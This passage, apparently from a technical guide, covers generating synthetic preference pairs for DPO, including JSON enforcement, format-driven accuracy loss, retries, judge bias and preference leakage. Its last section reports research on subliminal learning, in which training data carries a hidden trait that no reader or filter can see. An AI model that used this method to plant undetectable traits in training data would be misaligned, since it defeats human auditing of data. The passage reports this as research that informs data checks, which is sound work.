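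The triplet schema has three text fields and no nesting, so it is closer to the function calls than to the hard schemas, and any of these engines should handle it. Adding constraints such as a minimum length calls for more care, because an engine can accept a rule without enforcing it. On a separate official test suite with 45 categories, XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance in one.

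Speeds also varied widely. On the function-call schemas, an 8-billion-parameter model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without an engine, 6.4 with Guidance, 30.0 with llama.cpp and 30.3 with Outlines. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Generation was faster with Guidance than without an engine because Guidance fills in text that the schema fixes, such as field names, without running the model. It would speed up triplets much less, because they are mostly free text. These timings are from early 2025 and for one request at a time. According to the vLLM project, adding XGrammar made generation up to five times faster per token under load, so the choice of engine can matter for a large dataset.

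### A benchmark in which enforcement backfired

In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) had 21 models write four kinds of record, such as an order with a list of items. Each model wrote each record ten times at temperature 0, both with and without constrained decoding. A record counted as correct only if it matched the reference data. If it didn't, the program sent it back with the error message, up to three times.

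| Model | Plain JSON, first try | Plain JSON, after repairs | Enforced, first try | Enforced, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron | 75.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of all 21 | 71.3% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 81.7% |

Enforcement made little difference to most models, but a few did much worse on their first attempts, and one succeeded only with enforcement. Matveev suggests that the constraints pushed the larger models away from the text they would naturally write. The benchmark's summary ranks plain JSON first for accuracy even after repairs, but the averages are higher with enforcement. Most of that advantage comes from the small Qwen model. Without it, the averages after repairs are nearly equal, at 81.5% and 82.0%.

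The fall from 92.5% to 35.0% isn't good evidence against enforcing a schema, because the enforced runs used JSON mode, which guaranteed valid JSON but not the right fields. The prompt described the fields only in prose, so Hermes 4 405B may have chosen different field names or a different structure. Its recovery to 100% after it received the error messages would be consistent with that, but Matveev doesn't break down the errors. The test also had only four tasks, and repeating them at temperature 0 adds little information. Still, the results vary enough between models that a developer should try a few hundred calls with and without enforcement before generating a whole dataset.

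### Validation, retries and what they lose

Whatever the method, the program should validate each record before saving it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) counts a reply as passing if it parses as JSON and satisfies the schema, and scores the accuracy of the values separately. For triplets, the program should also confirm that the model finished normally, that neither response is blank, and that the two responses differ. These checks take little compute, but they don't establish whether the good response is actually better.

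If a record fails, the program can call the generator again. Suppose 95% of calls succeed and the program tries up to three times. If the tries are independent, the chance that all three fail is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

A dataset of 100,000 triplets would lose about a dozen, and the retries would add only about 5% to the number of calls.

In practice, failures are rarely independent. Suppose that 90% of prompts never fail and the other 10% fail half the time. The average success rate is still 95%, but the chance of three failures is now 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25%, or one in 80. The dataset loses 1,250 triplets instead of a dozen, and all of them come from the 10% of prompts that often fail.

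The difficult prompts probably call for code or long answers. If the generator has a 0.1% chance of getting each escape sequence wrong, the good answer in the Python example, which has eight, fails about 0.8% of the time. An answer with 200 fails about 18% of the time, and the program would still lose about one in 170 such answers after three independent tries. Long answers also reach the token limit more often. Dropping the failures therefore leaves a dataset with less code and shorter answers than the developer intended, and the developer can't detect the loss from the remaining records.

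At temperature 0, repeating a call will usually repeat the mistake. Adding the error message, as Matveev did, gives the model something to correct, but it doesn't always work. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% with plain JSON both before and after repairs. It is often better to fix the cause by raising the token limit for truncated records or switching from JSON to tags for code.

A developer needs the failed outputs to find out why they failed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) logs the prompt, schema, engine, raw output, parsing result, response time and token count for every record, because failures can come from any part of the system or from how the parts interact. With such a log, a developer can compare failure rates for code and prose, or for short and long answers, and generate replacements for whatever is missing.

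### What should the JSON contain?

One record can hold the whole triplet of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) generated such triplets to train models that argue for Flemish political parties. They divided the parties' 2019 election manifestos into passages and gave each to Gemma 3 27B in a single call at temperature 0.7. The schema required a list of triplets, and they prompted the model to identify every distinct policy in the passage and write at least one triplet. The prompt field holds a question a citizen might ask. The chosen response presents the party's policy in the first person, and the rejected response is a well-written answer that argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a position.

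This design suits the task because the number of policies varies by passage and the list can be any length. It also keeps each question with its two answers. The same file served for supervised training on the chosen responses and then for DPO. However, if a long list reaches the token limit, the program may lose every triplet in it. The label is also correct only if the generator puts the right text in the right field, which no schema can check. Van Mulders and colleagues evaluated the simulated negotiations between the trained models, not this way of generating pairs, so their results don't show whether separate calls would have worked better.

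If each response comes from its own call, as in RLCD, no JSON is necessary. The program can label each response according to the prompt that produced it, so the two can't be swapped unless the program has a bug. Code needs no escaping, and if one response fails, the program can retry it without discarding the other. However, each pair takes at least two calls, and the model can take the first response into account when writing the second only if the program includes it in the prompt.

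With plain text, the program also cannot separate a response from a remark about it. If the negative prompt produces an opening such as "Here is an unhelpful answer", that opening becomes part of the rejected response, like the score announcements that Xu and colleagues had to filter out. Asking for the response between tags would make such openings easier to remove.

The JSON can also leave out the responses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Little Giants*, wanted to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write better synthetic data for text-embedding models. For each prompt, the small model wrote a list of candidates, and GPT-4 returned a JSON object with three fields: a reason, the number of the best candidate and the number of the worst. The program then looked up those two texts and used them as the chosen and rejected responses for DPO.

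Having GPT-4 return numbers instead of the candidates' texts keeps the JSON short and prevents copying errors. It works only when the candidates already exist and a judge provides the label. Chen and colleagues found that the DPO stage helped a little. An embedding model trained on 230,000 of the resulting examples averaged 63.2 on a benchmark of 56 tasks, compared with 62.8 without that stage. They didn't test whether returning numbers worked better than returning the texts.

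Identifying responses by number is risky because a wrong number usually still points to a real response. The prompt in *Little Giants* tells GPT-4 to count from zero. In the published example, GPT-4 correctly gives the best candidate as 2, but calls the same candidate "the third entry" in its written reason. If it had returned 3, the record would have passed every format check and the program would have trained on the wrong text. Giving each candidate an arbitrary code, such as K7 or M2, and allowing only those codes in the schema would prevent that particular mistake.

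## Does asking for JSON change what the model writes?

A record can pass every format check and still contain a worse answer than the model would have written in plain text. In the Python example, the generator had to escape eight characters while explaining how to print a file line by line, which could have made the explanation worse. The loss in quality from formatting is the quality of answers in free text minus their quality in the required format. This loss could come from the request for JSON in the prompt, from constrained decoding, or from both.

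Almost all the measurements come from questions with a known answer, and none come from preference pairs, so applying any of these findings to pairs is an inference.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers from five models with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, but JSON mode often matched or beat free text when the model had to pick from a fixed list of labels.

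Some of the losses had mundane causes. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field every time on one task, so it answered before reasoning. On grade-school math, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% in free text and 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors, which may explain most of the drop.

The reply came from .txt, a company that sells structured generation. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed unequal prompts. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but never mentioned JSON or described the fields. Kurt wrote better prompts for Llama 3 8B and found that enforcing the structure slightly raised accuracy on all three reasoning tasks. The largest gain, from 73% to 77%, was on joining the last letters of four names.

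Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran Kurt's tests and noticed that on two of the three tasks, the "unstructured" prompts also requested JSON. Kurt had therefore mostly measured the effect of enforcement, while Tam and colleagues had measured the request and the enforcement together. When the comparison prompt didn't request JSON, Llama 3 8B still did about equally well with free text and structured output. GPT-4o-mini did too on two tasks, but on the third, which involves tracking objects through swaps, it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. Adding three worked examples widened the gap, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%.

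### Separating the request from the enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and a writing test. For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tests by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

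The results for JSON alone are more useful to someone generating pairs. These are the changes from free text, in percentage points, averaged over the three reasoning tests:

| Model | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −2.0 | −2.5 |
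| GPT-5 nano (closed) | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | +4.7 | +1.5 |

Every open model lost accuracy, while the three newer closed models did not. Much of the closed models' gain came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have led GPT-5.4 nano and Grok to work through the clues more reliably. Three models are too few to show that all current closed models avoid this loss, but developers have less reason to worry about it when they generate data with a current closed model than with a small open one.

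Better prompting didn't remove the loss. Describing the schema and adding examples both left most of it in place.

Enforcing JSON still seems worthwhile for generating data. With the open models, it raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2%, while accuracy fell from 56.4% to 54.3%. Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when the JSON was broken, but a training program often can't use those answers.

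Enforcing formats other than JSON can greatly reduce accuracy. When GPT-5.4 nano had to write its mathematics answers in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." When XML was requested but not enforced, its accuracy fell by less than three points. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output covered only JSON.

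Part of the loss seems to come from shorter answers. The open models' formatted answers were shorter than their free-text answers 71% of the time, typically by 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. The same effect may explain why PLURAL's heavily constrained first call produced short, blunt answers.

Writing a response to a user is more like the writing test in *The Format Tax* than like a logic puzzle, but that test used only LaTeX. Quality scores for five models, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. A judge gave similar scores after the researchers removed the markup, so the prose itself had become worse. The loss with JSON, which the paper didn't test for writing, could be much smaller, because a JSON answer is one string with some escaping, while a LaTeX document needs a preamble and commands throughout.

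Two smaller comparisons show that the size of the effect varies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied how models identify the constraints on editing text inside images, using matched free-text and JSON prompts on four models. Free text scored about 0.04 higher than JSON on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.087 for GPT-4o and 0.010 for Claude. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) found no difference, but it checked only 15 Russian words. Llama 3.3 70B made the same 41 mistakes in 75 word meanings with and without JSON.

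The effect of JSON also depends on how the generator was trained. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven small open models and found that enforced JSON often hurt chat models on tasks that involve writing an answer, but often helped base models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed 84.1% of explicit instructions in free text and 52.6% in enforced JSON. Some of those instructions concern punctuation and formatting, so the JSON wrapper may have made them harder to follow. On a reading test, the base version of Llama 3 8B improved from 42.5% to 59.6% with enforced JSON, probably because the format stopped it from rambling.

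Schall and de Melo also tried enforcing JSON while the prompt still called for ordinary text. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.6% on the reading test in that setup, compared with 71.5% when the prompt described the JSON.

### Can masking tokens make an answer worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning already written and $y^*$ the correct answer, which has $T$ tokens. At step $t$ on the way to $y^*$, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Constrained decoding divides each allowed token's probability by $Z_t$, so the probability of the whole correct answer becomes

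$$P_C(y^*\mid x,r) = \frac{P(y^*\mid x,r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(y^*\mid x,r)$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. Suppose a model would write the correct answer 60% of the time. If the allowed tokens hold 90% of the probability at two steps and all of it at the others, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.6/0.81, or about 74%.

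The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask. It also assumes that the format permits the correct answer, and that an answer counts as wrong if a program can't extract it.

Those assumptions explain how Lee and colleagues could still measure a 1.6-point loss from enforcement. They gave credit for correct answers in broken formats, and their mask covered the reasoning field as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues offer no guarantee when the reasoning is constrained, because the constraint may exclude useful lines of thought.

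The proof is less informative about preference pairs, because a question about a dense loaf has no single correct answer. Masking raises the probability of bad valid responses as well as good ones, as with the early closing quotation mark in the Python example, so the average quality of the valid responses could rise or fall.

In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The gains were most consistent, reaching 17.4%, when the constraint contained information about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. A schema for a triplet can specify only that each response is text, so a developer generating pairs can expect little of this benefit.

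### Writing first and formatting second

If writing and formatting interfere with each other, the model can do them separately. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024 by having the model answer in ordinary language, then using a second call to convert the answer to the required format. Accuracy stayed close to that of free text.

Lee and colleagues found the same with newer open models. Compared with writing directly in the format, the two-call method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but worsened it in 11 comparisons. On the writing test, the two-call method cut the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points, while the scratchpad didn't help.

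Nguyen and colleagues found that five of the six Qwen models they tested on the last-letters task did better when they wrote freely first, although a separate 32-billion-parameter model did the formatting. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts from there.

The one-call version suits mathematics because the model can do all its work in free text and then put a single number in the JSON. For a preference pair, though, the JSON has to contain both responses in full, so the model would write nearly everything under the format constraint or write it all twice, first in free text and then in JSON.

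Using a second call to format preference pairs has its own risk. The formatting model must copy two long texts exactly, and one of them is bad on purpose. The model might correct the mistake in the rejected response or tidy up its wording, and the record would still look normal. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

Generating each response in a separate plain-text call avoids this risk, because a program can then build the record. When both responses have to come from one call, Markdown headings may be the least harmful way to separate them. In *The Format Tax*, requesting Markdown lowered the open models' scores by 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for XML tags and 5.1 for JSON. In *Mind the Gap*, Markdown did about as well as free text. However, the ranking of formats varies by model, and if a response contains its own headings, the program could split the text in the wrong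 place.

### Does JSON make worse training data?

The closest evidence comes from AgoraBench, a benchmark that scores a generator by how much another model learns from its data. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had each generator write 10,000 examples, then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on them. The training was supervised, with one response per prompt. They measured the result against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model that Meta made from the same base:

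$$\text{performance gap recovered} = 100 \times \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{base model}}{\text{Meta's chat model} - \text{base model}}$$

If the base model scores 40 on a test, Meta's chat model 60 and the newly trained model 50, the data has recovered 50% of the gap.

Kim and colleagues compared their main prompts, which let the generator write in free form, with prompts that required JSON. They report that the free-form prompts did 4.45% better. This figure is in percentage points of the gap recovered, so in the example above, where the gap is 20 points, it would amount to about 0.9 points on the test.

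The average also hides where the loss occurred. They used three generators, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, and also tried a free-form prompt that a co-author had written in under ten minutes. The table averages the gap recovered over the three generators:

| What the generators wrote | Main free-form prompt | Hasty free-form prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coding problems with solutions | 52.1 | 42.4 | 28.5 |
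| Improved versions of existing code examples | 3.7 | −2.7 | 1.8 |
| New mathematics problems with solutions | 10.7 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Improved versions of existing mathematics examples | −1.9 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| New general instructions with responses | 10.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Improved versions of existing general examples | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Nearly all of the 4.45 points comes from the first row. Outside coding, the main prompt and the JSON prompt differ by an average of 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much.

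Code needs the most escaping in JSON, so a large loss there is plausible. But the main prompts took more than two hours of trial and error, and another co-author wrote the JSON versions, so some of the difference may come from the effort put into the prompts. In the first row, the hasty prompt also did about ten points worse than the main one. In the other five rows, the JSON prompt did better than the hasty one.

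This experiment gives almost no reason to avoid JSON for general instructions, which are closest to ordinary preference data, but a fairly good reason to test free text first for code. The generators all date from 2024, and newer ones may handle escaping better.

### Fewer different answers

JSON can also change which answer a model picks when many answers are acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", with four samples of each. The models replied with a plain word in one condition and put the word in a JSON field in another, with nothing enforcing the format.

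For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer was "serendipity". Its share rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

The effect over all 31 prompts was smaller. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its share among the other 43 models' answers. An answer given by half of them scores 1 bit, and one given by a quarter scores 2. The average fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, roughly as if a typical answer's share had risen from 29% to 33%.

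Enforcing the schema made little further difference. On the 36 models that supported it, the average was 1.56 bits when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced it. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the full set of prompts. Plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh favors the explanation that models learn to give standard answers in JSON and XML when they are trained to use software tools, though text inside data files may also tend to be conventional.

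These figures measure how similar the 44 models' answers are to one another, not how much each model repeats itself. Four samples from one model contained on average about 1.7 different answers in plain text and 1.6 in JSON. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the common answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most. Switching to JSON may therefore reduce variety only a little for a developer who uses one model, but more for a developer who uses several to get different answers, because JSON makes the models more alike.

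Asking for JSON can also introduce new habits. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 answered "cerulean" in all 20 JSON samples and in none of the 20 plain-text samples.

Parikh's study tested one-word answers, so it can't show whether asking for JSON would make the advice in full replies more alike. Two full replies about a dense loaf, for example, can begin with the same diagnosis and then give different advice. The study also used only one wording for each format request.

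The results probably apply best to the small choices a generator makes before it writes, such as the topic of an invented question, the name of a character or the flaw in the rejected response. If so, a program that draws the topic and the flaw from a list, as described earlier, would remove much of the problem. The manifesto passages that Van Mulders and colleagues used would have similarly reduced the problem for topics.

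### When one response loses more than the other

No published study seems to have generated the same preference pairs in JSON and in free text and then trained a model on each set, so what follows is inference.

If JSON lowers the quality of both responses equally, the gap between them stays the same. In the normal model of label errors, the rate of wrong labels therefore stays the same too, at about 24% for an average difference of 1. But the chosen responses are worse, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that this limits what the trained model can learn.

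If JSON lowers the quality of one response more than the other, it changes what the model learns from the pair. If the chosen responses lose 0.5 and the rejected ones lose nothing, the average difference shrinks to 0.5 and about 36% of the labels are wrong. This case seems more likely than the reverse, because a good response usually needs more reasoning, detail and code than a bad one. If only the rejected responses lose 0.5, about 14% of the labels are wrong, but the format causes part of the difference. DPO might then train the model to avoid badly escaped code, which it would never have written in an ordinary chat.

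JSON could also change the lengths of chosen and rejected responses unequally. A 200-word chosen response might shrink to 140 words in JSON, while an 80-word rejected response barely changes. That would weaken length as a spurious feature, but perhaps by removing useful detail.

The loss is most likely to be unequal when only one of the responses is written in JSON. This could easily happen with CLAIR if the strong model returns its revision in a JSON field and the rejected response is ordinary text. Any stylistic effects of the format, such as shorter or blunter sentences, would then appear only in the chosen responses and help to predict the label. Having both models write in the same format avoids this. Plain text is the safer choice for long responses or code.

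## How are generated pairs checked, and what do the checks miss?

Validating the format doesn't show whether the chosen response is actually better, so developers also have to check the labels.

### Correct answers and reward models

The most reliable check is a known correct answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this method for a large open model whose post-training data was more than 98% synthetic. Several intermediate versions of the model responded to each prompt. Many of the math problems came from datasets that include the answers, and a Python program could check whether a response followed an explicit instruction. NVIDIA then paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

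This works only if the model's attempts at a problem include both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, four independent attempts will include both with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. That is about 88% when $p$ is 0.5, but only 19% when $p$ is 0.95, so most pairs will come from problems of medium difficulty. A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning.

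Most prompts have no single correct answer. For these, NVIDIA first used a judge and later switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labeled examples. On the part of RewardBench where the two responses are hardest to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87% of the time. The judge did so 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, another judge, scored 70% on the same test.

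A reward model also shows how much better one response is than the other. Developers often use this margin to discard close pairs, as Dong and colleagues did for SynPO, but NVIDIA used it in training. DPO treats a slightly worse response and a terrible one alike, and NVIDIA found that this led the model to "unlearn" good rejected responses. NVIDIA's alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, trains the model to make the margin inside the DPO loss match the reward model's margin. One round of this, after DPO, raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 78.2. That round also used nearly twice as many pairs as the DPO stage, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain.

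### Asking the judge twice

Judges sometimes favor a response because it comes first or second. While NVIDIA was still using a judge, it showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept the pair only if the same response won both times.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, and its errors in the two orders are independent. It is right both times for 64% of pairs and wrong both times for 4%. The program keeps those 68%, and 64/68 of them, or about 94%, have the right label. In practice, a judge that misunderstands a question in one order will probably misunderstand it in the other. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then

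$$\text{share kept} = 0.68 + 0.32\rho, \qquad \text{share of kept labels that are right} = \frac{0.64 + 0.16\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the program keeps 84% of pairs, and about 86% of their labels are right. If the correlation is 1, it keeps every pair, so the labels are no more accurate than before.

Swapping the order of the two responses catches only errors that depend on position. If a judge always picks the first response, its choice changes with the order on every pair, and the program discards them all. A judge that always picks the longer response passes the check because it picks the same response in both orders.

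The example in NVIDIA's current documentation, *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, omits this check. A 30-billion-parameter model answers each prompt twice, once at temperature 0.9 and once at 0.3. The same model then picks the answer that is "more helpful and correct", using a schema that allows only A or B, and that answer becomes the chosen response.

The answer written at temperature 0.9 is always labeled A. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and picks A otherwise. If each answer is better in half of the pairs, A wins 60% of the time, and DPO trains the model to favor features of high-temperature text. Judging each pair again with the answers swapped, and keeping only pairs where the same answer wins both times, would remove the pairs where the judge picks A regardless of quality.

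NVIDIA advises widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results. But the schema has no option for a tie, so a judge that finds no difference has to name a winner anyway. A wider gap may also make judging easier mainly by making one answer less coherent, and the trained model doesn't need to unlearn incoherence at ordinary temperatures.

### Better prompts, more judges and outside information

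The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024), six models judged responses that people had already compared. The paper measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If both labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs.

GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.249 when it scored each response in a separate conversation, 0.372 when it was given both and picked one, and 0.382 to 0.401 when it was given both and scored each. Separate scoring was the worst method for all six models, and scoring both together was the best for five. The comparison is slightly unfair because the prompt for separate scoring still instructed the judge to begin by "comparing the two responses", though it was given only one. Still, comparing two close responses side by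 side is plausibly easier than applying the same standard in two conversations.

Arif and colleagues also tried juries, in which several models vote, and debates, in which three copies of a model take different roles and discuss the responses before voting. They used three sets of human judgments:

| Method | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
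| GPT-4o debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |
| Best jury on each test | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |

The third row overstates how well juries do, because it shows the best of 57 possible combinations on each test. The last row shows the jury that did best on MT-Bench, which did worse than GPT-4o alone on the other two tests. FairEval, where juries and debates seemed to help most, has only 80 examples. Arif and colleagues reasonably chose GPT-4o alone to label their pairs, but they left training a model on those pairs to future work.

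A judge can also be wrong because it lacks information. In *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o used tools to help it judge five responses from the model to be trained. It used web search and a reward model for text, and its tools for questions about images included programs that detect and outline objects. GPT-4o then rated each pair of best and worst responses. If the rating was too low, the system revised the prompts for both the generator and the judge and tried again.

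Zhou and colleagues checked 200 examples from the image task by hand. The judge was right 89.6% of the time with tools and feedback and 67.2% without them. With 100 examples in each group, the difference is about four standard errors, although the two groups contained different examples. The effect on the trained models was smaller for text and images than for robot control:

| Average score after training | Judge alone | With tools | With tools and feedback |
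|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks | 56.9 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Questions about images | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Robot control | 28.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

For an open-ended question like the one about bread, a web search might catch a false claim about yeast, but it wouldn't show which of two accurate answers is more useful.

### Reading a sample

People can notice faults that a judge's prompt doesn't mention, but they can read only a small part of a large dataset. PLURAL's audit covered 50 triplets. If 49 of them were faithful, as the reported 98% suggests, the true share could plausibly be from 89% to nearly 100%. If the true share were 95%, an audit of 800 triplets would usually estimate it to within 1.5 points.

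The task given to readers also matters. Zhou and colleagues had people rate 800 examples for difficulty and their satisfaction with the data, and the ratings were generally good. Asking people to pick the better response without seeing the labels, as in the proposed test of few-shot prompts, is a stricter check. The sample should also include some discarded pairs so the developer can see what the filter is removing.

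### Filters remove the hard pairs

Suppose half of the pairs are easy and half are hard, and the judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones. Its average accuracy is still 80%. If its errors in the two orders are independent, the swapped-order test keeps about 90% of the easy pairs but only 54% of the hard ones. Hard pairs fall from half of the data to 38%, and about 22% of the remaining hard pairs still have the wrong label.

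The trained model therefore gets fewer chances to learn fine distinctions, and many of the ones it gets teach it the wrong thing. Discarding pairs with a small reward margin has a similar effect. It is better to send the disagreements to a stronger judge or to a person. A weak judge can do more harm than the errors it is meant to catch, as Yang and colleagues found when they replaced RLCD's construction labels with the judgments of a 7B model.

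### Judges prefer the text of related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors models trained on text it generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used supervised training to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge the trained models against one another.

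The leakage score measures how much better a trained model does with its own generator as the judge. For example, if each of two judges gives its own trained model a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that model 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the generator:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
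|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias did not appear between GPT-4o and Llama, where the score was −0.1%, perhaps because their styles are more alike. Style seems to be part of the cause, since rewriting the answers to neutralize it cut the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize answers from their own trained models, so asking a judge whether it is biased probably won't help.

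With DPO, the score was only 5.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs transfers less of the generator's style. But in the DPO test, the generators labeled pairs of responses instead of writing the training answers, which could explain the drop equally well. The leakage could be larger when a related model writes the chosen responses.

These experiments measured bias in judging trained models, not in filtering pairs, but the same bias could affect a filter. If one model writes all the chosen responses and a closely related model checks the labels, the judge may approve a bad chosen response because its style is familiar. The judge should therefore come from a different family, and the final evaluation should use a third model. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they are unrelated, because a model trained on GPT-4o's answers counts as related to GPT-4o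 even if another company made it.

Judges from different model families can share a preference. In Arif and colleagues' FairEval test, GPT-4o favored Vicuna-13B, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, over GPT-3.5 Turbo more often than people did. But Llama 3.1 8B favored Vicuna even more strongly, so both judges may just have favored Vicuna's style. Using a judge from another family wouldn't have corrected that. A classifier that uses only formatting, like the one Curci and colleagues used, can reveal such a preference where a second judge might share it.

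### Traits that no reader can see

A reader, human or model, can check only what the text shows. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it, which they called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves cats.
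2. The model responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. Another model trains on those responses.
4. The researchers ask the trained model for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A reader could find nothing about cats in the numbers. But the prompt makes some number sequences slightly more probable than others, and over thousands of examples these small differences can move the trained model towards the behavior that produced them.

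The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same base model, but even then it can fail. In Hu and colleagues' tests, two Llama 3 models hardly changed after training on their own prompted outputs until the researchers altered the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is usually absent when training updates all of a model's weights. It can be strong with low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters and needs fewer computing resources, and it grows with more data. Small projects often use low-rank adaptation, so they may be more exposed to the effect than large ones.

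Ordinary prose can also pass a model's traits to another model trained on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases written by a model with a system prompt to love a particular animal. The source sentences had nothing to do with animals, and a filter removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. Rewriting methods such as CLAIR may have the same problem, because a revision can be accurate and still carry a trait of the model that wrote it.

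These results come from supervised training on single responses. For preference pairs, the safest generator in this respect is probably the model being trained, with no special prompt, since it has no foreign trait to pass on. Adding a persona or a contrasting instruction gives it one, even if the text shows no sign of it.

### Can labels carry a trait by themselves?

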